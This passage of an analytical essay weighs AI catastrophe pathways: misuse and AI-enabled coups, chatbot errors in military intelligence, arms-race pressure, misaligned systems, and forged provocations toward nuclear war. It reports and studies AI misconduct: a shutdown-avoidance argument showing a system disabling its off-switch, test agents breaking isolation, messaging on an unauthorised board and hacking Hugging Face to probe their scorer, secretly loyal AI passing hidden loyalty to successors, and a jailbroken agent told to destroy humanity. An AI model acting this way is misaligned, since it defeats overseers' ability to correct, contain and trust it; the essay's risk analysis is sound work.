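A person could also release an agent and tell it to be destructive. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project got around the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". It gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people. It achieved nothing because it could not plan far ahead, break into computers, or survive and spread, so it is mainly useful as evidence that someone is willing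 to give an agent such instructions.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several kinds of people who might release a capable successor. Some think that AI should replace humanity, or at least that nobody should resist if it does. Others may grow attached to chatbots and want to set them free, or lose their livelihoods to automation and want revenge. They also say that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 per cent of the population. That would be more than 200 million people worldwide, nearly all of whom never try to kill large numbers of strangers, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of potential attackers. If it belongs anywhere, it belongs in N, and it shows how small p can be even in a group that sounds dangerous.

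### A faction that seizes power

According to the argument from numbers, each additional person with a dangerous capability adds to the risk. But a seizure of power is most likely when very few people have the capability and nobody else can check them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse, by citizens, from "top-down" misuse, by governments and companies. They warn that strict control of AI to prevent bottom-up misuse could make top-down misuse easier.

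The fullest account of the danger from powerful people is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that no system came close in April 2025. They think such AI could let a small group or even one person take over a state, including an established democracy. They consider the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects.

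Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems with what the report calls singular loyalty would obey one leader and replace the people who might refuse. A leader could obtain such systems without announcing a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival leads a military to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state argues that they should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. This gap might go unfixed because it is hard to write rules for a constitutional crisis in which different authorities disagree about what is legal.

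A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while pursuing the interests of someone else, most plausibly an executive of the company that built it. In 2025 this would have been difficult to arrange unnoticed, because it takes a lot of technical work that many employees could see. If AI systems did the research themselves, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. Testing the equipment when the military buys it might then be too late, because the systems that designed it would already have worked to help it pass. Davidson and colleagues distinguish secret loyalty from a simple backdoor, which produces a few abnormal actions in response to a chosen signal. A secretly loyal system would look for ways to help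 the person it serves, even in situations that nobody had foreseen.

The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, can arise even if no one has put AI into the army or the civil service. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading project or a government decision to centralise development could leave one project far ahead. Security rules might then bar most of its staff from the best models, while its leaders insist on access for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if the system used computation as efficiently as a brain does. The range is wide because little is known about the brain's efficiency, but even a million copies would be a very large staff for one person. A leader could use them to find flaws in military software, build weapons in secret, or plan an ordinary political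 takeover.

The three factors reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can use it to plant hidden loyalties in other systems, which can then give everyone else bad advice. A plotter also wouldn't have to control the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Coups on that scale succeed because the rest of the armed forces stay out, so a plotter who could hack or confuse the other units might need only a small force.

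An AI-enabled coup could be worse than earlier coups because the resulting regime might never fall. The new ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems, and strikes or civil disobedience would lose their force if AI did the work. If the coup took place in the country that led in AI, the new ruler might go on to dominate other countries. That would require a very large technological lead. Without one, the coup could still produce a lasting tyranny in one state, though other powers would remain to oppose it.

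Davidson and colleagues think the danger of an AI-enabled coup exists whether or not developers solve alignment. If developers solve it, they can align systems to one person. If they fail without knowing it, a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. A commenter on the announcement of their report, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that an attempted coup would also make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and cannot easily bring in other people to monitor it. If so, some coup attempts would end in such a takeover, and it would be arbitrary to attribute the harm entirely to misuse or entirely to misalignment.

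### Manufactured emergencies

Davidson and colleagues expect less scrutiny in a crisis. War or the threat of it could push a military to deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly, and a pandemic or natural disaster could let a head of state use emergency powers to do the same in government. Their analysis mostly takes the crisis as given. But a faction that would benefit from an emergency has a motive to create one, and one of their scenarios includes a crisis created this way.

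In that scenario, a head of state centralises AI development and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. His systems also carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, which others attribute to a foreign power, and he invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and nobody can stop him. The attack is a false-flag operation and an engineered conflict inside a state. However, the report covers it in only part of a sentence and doesn't estimate how likely such a step would be.

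This plot avoids some of the difficulties that a foreign provoker faces. The head of state commands many of the agencies that would investigate the attack, and he may be able to keep evidence from outside experts. He has to convince only enough of his own legislators, judges and officers, rather than a rival's generals, and only until he has the new powers. An emergency law is also a much smaller request than a nuclear strike. But the accused country knows that it is innocent and may be able to prove it. If it is a nuclear power, a pretext meant for use at home could start the kind of international crisis that Johnson describes, even if the plotter does not want a war.

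Another scenario in the report involves a false consensus rather than a false emergency. During a dispute with a foreign adversary, a group of officers decides that the civilian government is endangering the country. Most of the military has come to rely on the same AI adviser, and the officers hack it to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, which discourages opponents from acting. Here the claim would come from a source that other officers had learned to trust, and colleagues who had consulted the same system would repeat it.

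### Few people want total destruction

The most obvious objection to the misuse view is that hardly anyone wants human extinction. Terrorists usually have a cause and a community they hope will survive, governments have countries to protect, and criminals need people to steal from. The argument from numbers works for extinction only if p is more than negligible among people who could cause it, and p might be close to zero because so few people want extinction.

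Part of the reply is that even a few people can be enough. Aum Shinrikyo had the aim, and if a capability spread widely, one person with the same aim could cause a catastrophe. Amodei adds that advances in biology might eventually allow attacks on people of particular ancestries. This would give a motive to someone who hates one group and wants his own to live, although such a weapon might also harm people outside the targeted group.

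Most of the reply concerns people who never wanted a catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts reckless deployment as misuse, along with intentional harm. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills because it hopes to save lives. If many teams hold similar systems, the least cautious team determines whether one gets published, and a stranger can then turn it into a weapon. A government that builds a cyber dead hand also hopes never to use it. These cases make catastrophe more plausible, but they also broaden the definition of misuse. If misuse requires intent to harm, the research team has not misused anything, and its decision belongs under negligence or competition. Including recklessness to answer the objection therefore counts some of the danger from rival pathways as misuse.

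The objection from motive is strong against a deliberate attempt to kill everyone but weak against an attempt to rule everyone, because a person who seizes a state intends to do so and the seizure is itself the harm. Davidson and colleagues list personal glory, ideology, and the belief that something terrible will happen unless the right person takes charge as possible motives. They add that the most plausible plotter starts out seeking only moderate power and might consider a coup only when an easy opportunity appears. They don't say how many such people there are, but history gives some indication. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, most of them outside mature democracies.

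## The case that accidents, competition and misaligned systems are the greater danger

An AI catastrophe may happen without anyone intending it. People who hold this view argue that errors are frequent, that competition removes the checks that would catch them, and that a capable AI system with the wrong aims would resist correction. These arguments support one another, but the people who make them often disagree. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats ordinary military error as the real danger and complains that warnings about rogue AI remain vague about how it would end humanity.

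### Errors need no plotter

An error can create false evidence that leads to war without anyone trying to provoke one. Errors may also be much more common than deliberate plots. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel generated tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's own AI platform, within five months. Suppose there were 20 million prompts, and one answer in a million put a false claim in front of somebody who could order the use of force. That error rate is invented, but it would produce 20 false alarms in five months, more than most forgers could produce.

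Warning systems gave false alarms long before AI. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and American aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and none of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons.

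The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol and refused to report the alarm as a confirmed attack, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. He later said that nobody above him would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* attributes his decision more to instinct than to formal protocol, and leaves open whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion.

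Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A system trained on peacetime military activity may perform badly in a crisis.

AI could also make one error look like several pieces of evidence. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" disappears along the way, and the officer at the end sees three agreeing reports that all come from the same fictional event.

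These old alarms are ambiguous evidence, because they show both that errors happen and that somebody caught them in time. The safe record is also too short to be very reassuring. If there had been ten serious false alarms, each with a one-in-four chance of ending in war, all ten would still have ended peacefully about 6 per cent of the time. In a shooting war, the checks can fail. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack from Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American jet for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to the Navy investigation described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

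### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes the clearest recent example of an AI error. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report prepared using AI circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

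The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's story, the analyst entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the error and the chatbot's role in it.

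The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the chatbot's answer reached the commander as a normal intelligence report, a kind of document that commanders are used to relying on. A commander who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from. Readers of the report did not know that a machine was involved. They trusted its format and the analyst who seemed to have written it, so automation bias cannot explain their trust.

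Everything known about the episode comes from people CNN did not name. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. Outlets that summarised the story disagree on whether the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" came from one source or two. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN.

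CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew of the mistake before sending it. Reports also differ on how the secret material got into the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst entered it, while Ynetnews says the system drew on intelligence in government databases. If Ynetnews is right, an analyst could receive a wrong answer without having seen the evidence behind it.

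"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious confrontation, but a war would also have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating. Biddle goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, but he does not supply the many additional steps this would require. If CNN's sources are right, the episode is strong evidence that an error can go uncaught until armed forces are moving, but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. One source also told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. If so, this may just be the case that became public.

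### How competition removes safeguards

Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, said in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that the chatbot was not designed for targeting and probably should not have been used for it. People who see competition as the main danger would ask why the chatbot was available without a rule against that use. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a strategy to spread AI across a workforce of roughly 3 million and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Ynetnews reports that fear of falling behind China was part of the motive. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it, and veteran intelligence officers said the tools increase the pressure to produce reports quickly. This does not prove that the strategy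 caused the error, but each of these decisions could have made a false report more likely without anyone intending it.

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this argument. Several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and each thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability, it can raise its safety level only to 0.2 before a rival that takes no precautions overtakes it, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.9, the chance would be 10 per cent. In the model, adding teams increases the danger, and so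 does better information about how close the race is.

In the model, precautions always slow a team down and the teams cannot make a deal. Neither assumption is quite true. An unreliable product loses customers, and an army that shoots down its own aircraft has a reason to slow down. Some leaders of the competing AI companies now favour a deal, at least in public. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to pace the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and Arab News reports that two of his main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, agreed. Their agreement supports the view that competition leads developers to neglect precautions. It is weaker evidence that any of them will slow down while the others are looking for a chance to get ahead.

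Military competition can also weaken human control over strikes, even while everyone still officially supports it, because the people approving strikes can be left with no time to check them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he also praised AI tools for doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Arab News cites reports that Israeli analysts using AI went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Over a full year, that pace would produce more than 700 times as many targets.

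The checking also takes skills that armies can lose. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon work on AI, thinks targeting declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He does not accept this as an excuse for failing to verify intelligence.

Nuclear competition could lead to war even if every system works. Surveillance that finds a rival's weapons threatens its secure second strike, and the rival will then scramble to restore the balance by any means it can, according to a 2018 World Economic Forum article. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and disable the weapon beforehand. Most Cold War false alarms involved missiles that seemed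 to be already in flight. A system that predicts launches could raise the alarm while the missiles are still on the ground and the other government may not have decided whether to launch them. Each side would call its own measures defensive, as the governments of 1914 did.

### Systems that resist correction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. As Biddle reports, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague, agreed and estimated the chance that AI exterminates humanity at over 10 per cent. These statements are evidence of what some insiders believe, but give little of their reasoning.

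The best-known recent version of the reasoning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It begins with how modern AI is made. Engineers adjust a vast set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar carries energy. Humans then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A system trained to be helpful might likewise end up with an aim that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

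Developers could fix a wrong aim if the system let them, but almost any aim gives a system a reason to stay switched on and unchanged. Suppose a system's only aim is to finish a task, and it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if left alone. A 20 per cent chance that its overseers will switch it off first lowers its overall chance to 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). Disabling the switch would remove that risk, though the effort involved would reduce its chance of finishing without interruption from 90 to 85 per cent. A system that chose whatever made success most likely would disable the switch, even if it had no hatred of anyone or fear of death.

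Such a system also might not share people's interest in human survival. Fear of losing its population restrains a government from provoking a nuclear war, but an AI system needs electricity and computers, not harvests or a breathable atmosphere. If it could maintain its own machines, the threat of retaliation would do little to deter it. Today's systems depend on power stations and chip factories that people operate, so a system that planned ahead would have good reason to keep those people alive until it could replace them. The argument therefore applies to systems much more capable than current ones.

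Some designs would avoid this problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a machine that is unsure what a person wants and treats the person's wish to switch it off as evidence of what they want. Such a machine has a reason to allow the shutdown, provided the person's choices are reasonably sensible and the machine stays unsure. Whether developers can reliably train this attitude into a very capable system is one of the main points in dispute.

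Biddle's complaint about vagueness can also be answered by pointing out that a novice can predict that a chess program will beat him without knowing which moves it will make. But the novice has seen the program win thousands of games, and nobody has seen a superhuman AI compete with humanity. For now, the evidence has to come from weaker systems that escaped their developers' control in small ways.

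### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most instructive case took place in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The company hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic later disclosed break-ins of its own. Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI had advantages that a government under attack would lack, since the agents were its own and it could examine what they had done. A nuclear-armed state that suffered a similar intrusion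 during a crisis would be asking a rival, who might not know the answer or might lie. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, far less than the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's finding.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answer keys.

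This motive supports part of the misalignment argument. The agents were pursuing something close to their assigned task, and another company's security was in the way. They did not need hostility towards Hugging Face or a desire for power to attack it. Whether this was misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense depends on whether the agents knew they were causing harm, and METR's finding about motive does not settle that. The failed isolation was also plainly a human error.

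METR's finding gives less support to the claim that a system will fight for its own survival, because curiosity about a scoring program is very different from a plan to prevent shutdown. The number of agents should worry anyone thinking about war. One agent's mistake might stay small, but here hundreds joined the same unauthorised attack, and an outside investigator could easily have mistaken the damage for the work of a state.

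### Accurate information can also lead to war

Writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security policy specialist Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could cause a nuclear war even without a false report or a runaway agent, and while people nominally remain in charge. The AI would only have to put more pressure on judgement that is already unreliable. It would not have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend harm.

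The argument starts with "psychic numbing", the failure of human feelings to keep pace with the number of people who suffer. In a survey experiment that illustrates this, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many, support was four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent.

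The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, which suggests that comparison reduces numbing. But total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller strike, because 100,000 deaths looked better next to 2 million.

None of this required false information, and Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI's output more accurate cannot by itself make leaders give suffering its proper weight. Leaders' attention is also limited. In a crisis, focusing on saving troops or stopping an attack can keep them from considering remote consequences such as ruined harvests and mass starvation, and AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. In one of Slovic and Lin's hypothetical cases, the AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried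 official interprets the movement as a threat.

The experiment did not involve AI. Its participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, with no advisers and no enemy able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It supports the claim about human judgement better than the claim that AI makes that judgement worse. Researchers have put language models in the place of leaders in war games, but Slovic and Lin are concerned with the human leaders, whom better software would not replace. They also warn that a Pentagon review seeking to give the president "more options" for launching nuclear weapons in a crisis could lower the threshold for using them. When participants compared two strikes side by side, the worse one made the other seem more acceptable, and a longer list of options could have the same effect even if every estimate on it was correct.

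### The reply from the misuse side

Someone who regards deliberate misuse as the main danger can accept nearly all of this and draw a different conclusion, because an adversary could exploit any weakness that could cause an accident. A chatbot that can misread a genuine manifest might also be misled by a false one, and the standard format would hide the forgery as well as it hid the error. Intelligence officials have warned about corrupted data as well as inaccurate data, according to Israel National News. If identifying runaway agents takes days, an attacker could pass off his own intrusion as theirs. Militaries that skip tests to keep up with rivals leave him more openings. Psychic numbing also helps him, since the leader he deceives may not feel the difference between a limited strike and an enormous one.

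An adversary can also choose when to act. In the invented figures used earlier for a provocation, a false item had about a 6 per cent chance of leading to war in ordinary times and 36 per cent in a crisis. If crises take up a tenth of the time, an error that arrives at random has about a 9 per cent chance of leading to war (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 36). An adversary who waits for a crisis has a 36 per cent chance, so a deliberate attempt is about four times as likely to lead to war as a random error.

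On those numbers, errors would still be the larger danger if they were more than four times as common as plots, which seems likely for an organisation that sends an AI system tens of millions of prompts. Errors do not occur at random times either. The report about the Chinese ship appeared during a war, when analysts were rushed and commanders were ready to act. A weakness that an adversary could exploit may also cause harm before any adversary finds it.

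The reply is weakest against misalignment. An adversary can exploit a system that treats false documents as true or follows any user's instructions, but a system that resists correction by its own developers would probably resist his instructions too. He could still release it and hope for destruction, though he would have no more control than anyone else over what followed.

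## Would a fabricated provocation lead to war?

Sceptics can point first to the Cold War, which lasted more than forty years without a catalytic war, despite several crises that a third party could have exploited. This record would be more reassuring if someone had tried to provoke such a war and failed. Without a well-documented attempt, it shows that catalytic wars are rare but gives little evidence of how often a provocation would work.

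Some Cold War strategists also took the idea seriously. Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, listed "Catalytic and Anonymous War" among the dangers of a world where many countries had nuclear weapons. He imagined a government that loses two cities to submarine-launched missiles and cannot tell whose submarines fired them. If one country were the obvious suspect, a third power could launch the attack with less risk of being caught. Kahn also described a large power staging a missile launch by a small one as an excuse to disarm it by force.

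Most of these plots require the provoker to have a nuclear weapon. Kahn feared a world in which many states had them, but only nine do today. The absence of catalytic war may therefore partly reflect how few actors could have started one by his methods. Forging evidence does not require a nuclear weapon, so the absence of past catalytic wars is weaker evidence about whether forgery would work.

### Why a government might wait

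The economist Thomas Schelling gave the sceptics a better argument. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) reviewed the popular novels about accidental war and observed that accidents are easy to imagine, but it is hard to trace how one would lead to war. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." He applied the same argument to mischief by third parties. A government that receives alarming evidence still has to choose between striking and waiting, and he thought it would hurry only if striking first brought an enormous advantage. If an hour's delay does no harm, it can wait for better evidence.

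Schelling gives no formula, but a simple one captures the comparison. Let p be the chance that the rival is about to attack, F the government's losses in a war it starts, and S its losses in a war the rival starts. If peace brings no losses, the expected loss is p × S from waiting and F from striking, so striking looks better only when p is greater than F/S. A government that expects to lose 60 million people if it strikes first and 100 million if it is struck first would need to be more than 60 per cent sure of an attack. If its missiles are on hidden submarines, the rival gains little by going first, and the government's losses might be 95 million if it strikes first and 100 million if it is struck first. It would then need to be more than 95 per cent sure.

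How far a forgery can raise p depends on what officials already believe. Suppose they think a certain video would be 100 times more likely to appear before a real attack than at other times. If they had put the chance of attack at one in a thousand, the video would raise their estimate to about 9 per cent. In a crisis, when they might already put it at 10 per cent, the same video would raise it to about 92 per cent. An estimate that high would justify a strike by the government with vulnerable missiles, but not by the one with submarines.

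An independent check can undo much of this. Suppose satellites look for launch preparations and find none, a result 20 times more likely if no attack is coming than if one is. The probability of an attack falls from 92 per cent to about 36 per cent, and neither government has reason to strike. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sceptics consider secure forces and separate sources of information so important.

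Schelling's argument is weaker for a state that relies on warning. He wrote that a force able to react within fifteen minutes deters attack but "poses an awful choice" whenever an alarm sounds, because waiting risks losing the force and acting risks a war by mistake. States prepared to launch on warning still face that choice today. Each side also knows that the other may feel pressed to strike, which gives it another reason to hurry. Making retaliation more terrible does not solve this, because a leader who expects an attack anyway may think striking first is the cautious option.

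New weapons may also give leaders less time to check whether an attack is real. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Gliding hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. The essay adds that people under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, but had time to discard them.

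### Human control and hotlines

AI Frontiers makes a strong case that no government will let a machine decide on nuclear war. Leaders rarely doubt their own judgement enough to give up such an important decision, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that sought AI for nuclear decisions.

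This is good evidence against a machine launching the weapons by itself, but not against Dumbacher's point that a forgery can deceive the human in control. AI Frontiers itself treats deception as one of the more realistic dangers. It claims that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, but describes no particular case.

Communication between rivals is a more direct safeguard, because a government accused of preparing an attack can deny it and offer proof. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the Washington–Moscow hotline agreement to a December 1962 American working paper on war caused by accident, miscalculation or failed communication. The hotline was meant to prevent dangerous delays and misreadings. Schelling had suggested something similar two years earlier. He thought that after an accident or third-party mischief, each side could tell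 the other that it knew what had happened and ask it to "sit still until the dust settles".

Talks between leaders can still fail if neither can back down in public without serious political damage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that leaders need arrangements that let both sides claim success. A forged atrocity or insult could make it harder for both sides to do so, even after experts have exposed it, because an angry public may not accept the correction.

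A chapter on policy towards China from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, goes further and calls accidental war "mythic". It argues that Beijing knows unintentional wars do not happen, and may have risked more close encounters with American ships and aircraft because Washington fears such a war. Schelling would agree that wars require decisions. But a leader who strikes because of a forged video also makes a decision, so a fabricated provocation could lead to war even if no war starts by accident.

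### A threat over an invented story

The clearest case of a fabricated story deceiving a senior official in a nuclear state did not involve AI. In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. The report attributed the threat to a man who had left office as Israel's defence minister months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, still replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, a message the Modern War Institute describes as a thinly veiled threat.

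Israel's defence ministry publicly denied the report the next day. The hoax affected what a Pakistani minister said, but there is no public sign that Pakistan changed its military plans or the alert status of its nuclear forces.

The case counts against the idea that officials check alarming claims before they respond. A crude story was enough to provoke Asif, even though nothing forced him to answer quickly. The case also supports the sceptics, because a simple denial ended the matter even though Pakistan does not recognise Israel. However, the two countries were not in a crisis, and Israel had no reason to treat the message as a sign of imminent attack. The episode therefore does not show what would happen if the target of such a threat were already afraid.

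### The false surrender of 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a fabricated video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. In it he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their weapons. The video also spread on social media, but it was poorly made. The head did not fit the body, and the voice sounded wrong.

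Zelensky answered the same day with a video of his own. Ukrainian officials had warned about two weeks earlier that Russia might use such a fake, so journalists and soldiers were prepared. Some viewers may have believed the fake for a few hours, but no Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it, and the government did not change its policy.

Ukraine had several advantages that the victim of a catalytic plot might lack. The video impersonated the country's own president, who could immediately show that it was fake. Soldiers also had reason to doubt it because it contradicted his conduct since the war began. A video of an enemy general planning an attack would fit what a frightened government already expected, and the general himself would be the person best able to deny it. Forgeries have also become much more convincing since 2022. The case shows that preparation and a quick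 response can defeat a bad fake, but not how a government would handle a convincing one about its rival.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to the dangerous conditions in Johnson's scenarios. He had already cited their 2019 crisis as an example of how social media, disputed territory and nuclear threats might combine. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan after a deadly attack on tourists in Kashmir. The two nuclear powers exchanged missile and drone strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May.

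False material spread throughout those four days. One deepfake, altered from footage of a press conference the previous year, seemed to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that his side had lost two fighter jets. Several Indian news organisations reported the admission as real before the fake came to light. Indian television channels also announced an attack on the port of Karachi that never happened.

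A forgery also reached a senior official. On 15 May Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the British newspaper *The Daily Telegraph* had praised his country's air force on its front page. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed the page as a fake that had been circulating online. The fighting had already ended, so Dar's mistake could not have affected the decision to stop.

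The known fakes deceived journalists, large audiences and at least one minister for hours or days. No public evidence shows that either government ordered, changed or cancelled a strike because of one. This is only partly reassuring, because both governments keep their military deliberations secret, and a fake's influence on a targeting decision might not become public for decades.

The content of the fakes matters too. The false admission about the jets made India appear to be winning, and the false front page flattered Pakistanis. Neither gave a government reason to think it was about to lose its weapons. Forgeries that showed the other side preparing to escalate would be more dangerous. The ceasefire also supports the sceptics' point about communication, since the two armies' heads of operations agreed it by telephone, a channel that stayed open despite the false television news.

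### When false evidence has changed a decision

Older cases show that false evidence can contribute to military action, even when doubts surface before the action begins. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese torpedo attack that almost certainly did not happen. Within hours, their commander reported his doubts and asked for a full evaluation before any further action. Intercepted messages seemed to confirm the attack, but analysts had misread them. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force.

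Forged letters played a part in the argument over invading Iraq in 2003. They described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and reports based on them had reached American intelligence through an allied service by early 2002. International inspectors received copies of the letters in February 2003 and told the United Nations Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The letters were only a small part of the case for war, but claims based on them had remained in the intelligence system for more than a year.

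These cases weaken the claim that a second source or a prompt correction will stop a government from acting. In 1964 the second source was wrong, and in 2003 the correction made no difference. But in both cases American leaders were already considering force against a much weaker country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. F in the earlier calculation was therefore small, so they needed less certainty. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, the United States did not attack, even though the Modern War Institute notes that it took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack.

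History therefore supports a limited version of the catalytic argument. A forgery might help start a conventional war when the deceived government already leans towards war and expects to win. But if that government would soon have attacked anyway, the forgery would change little. The evidence that a forgery could move a cautious leader to start a nuclear war is much weaker.

### The King's College war games

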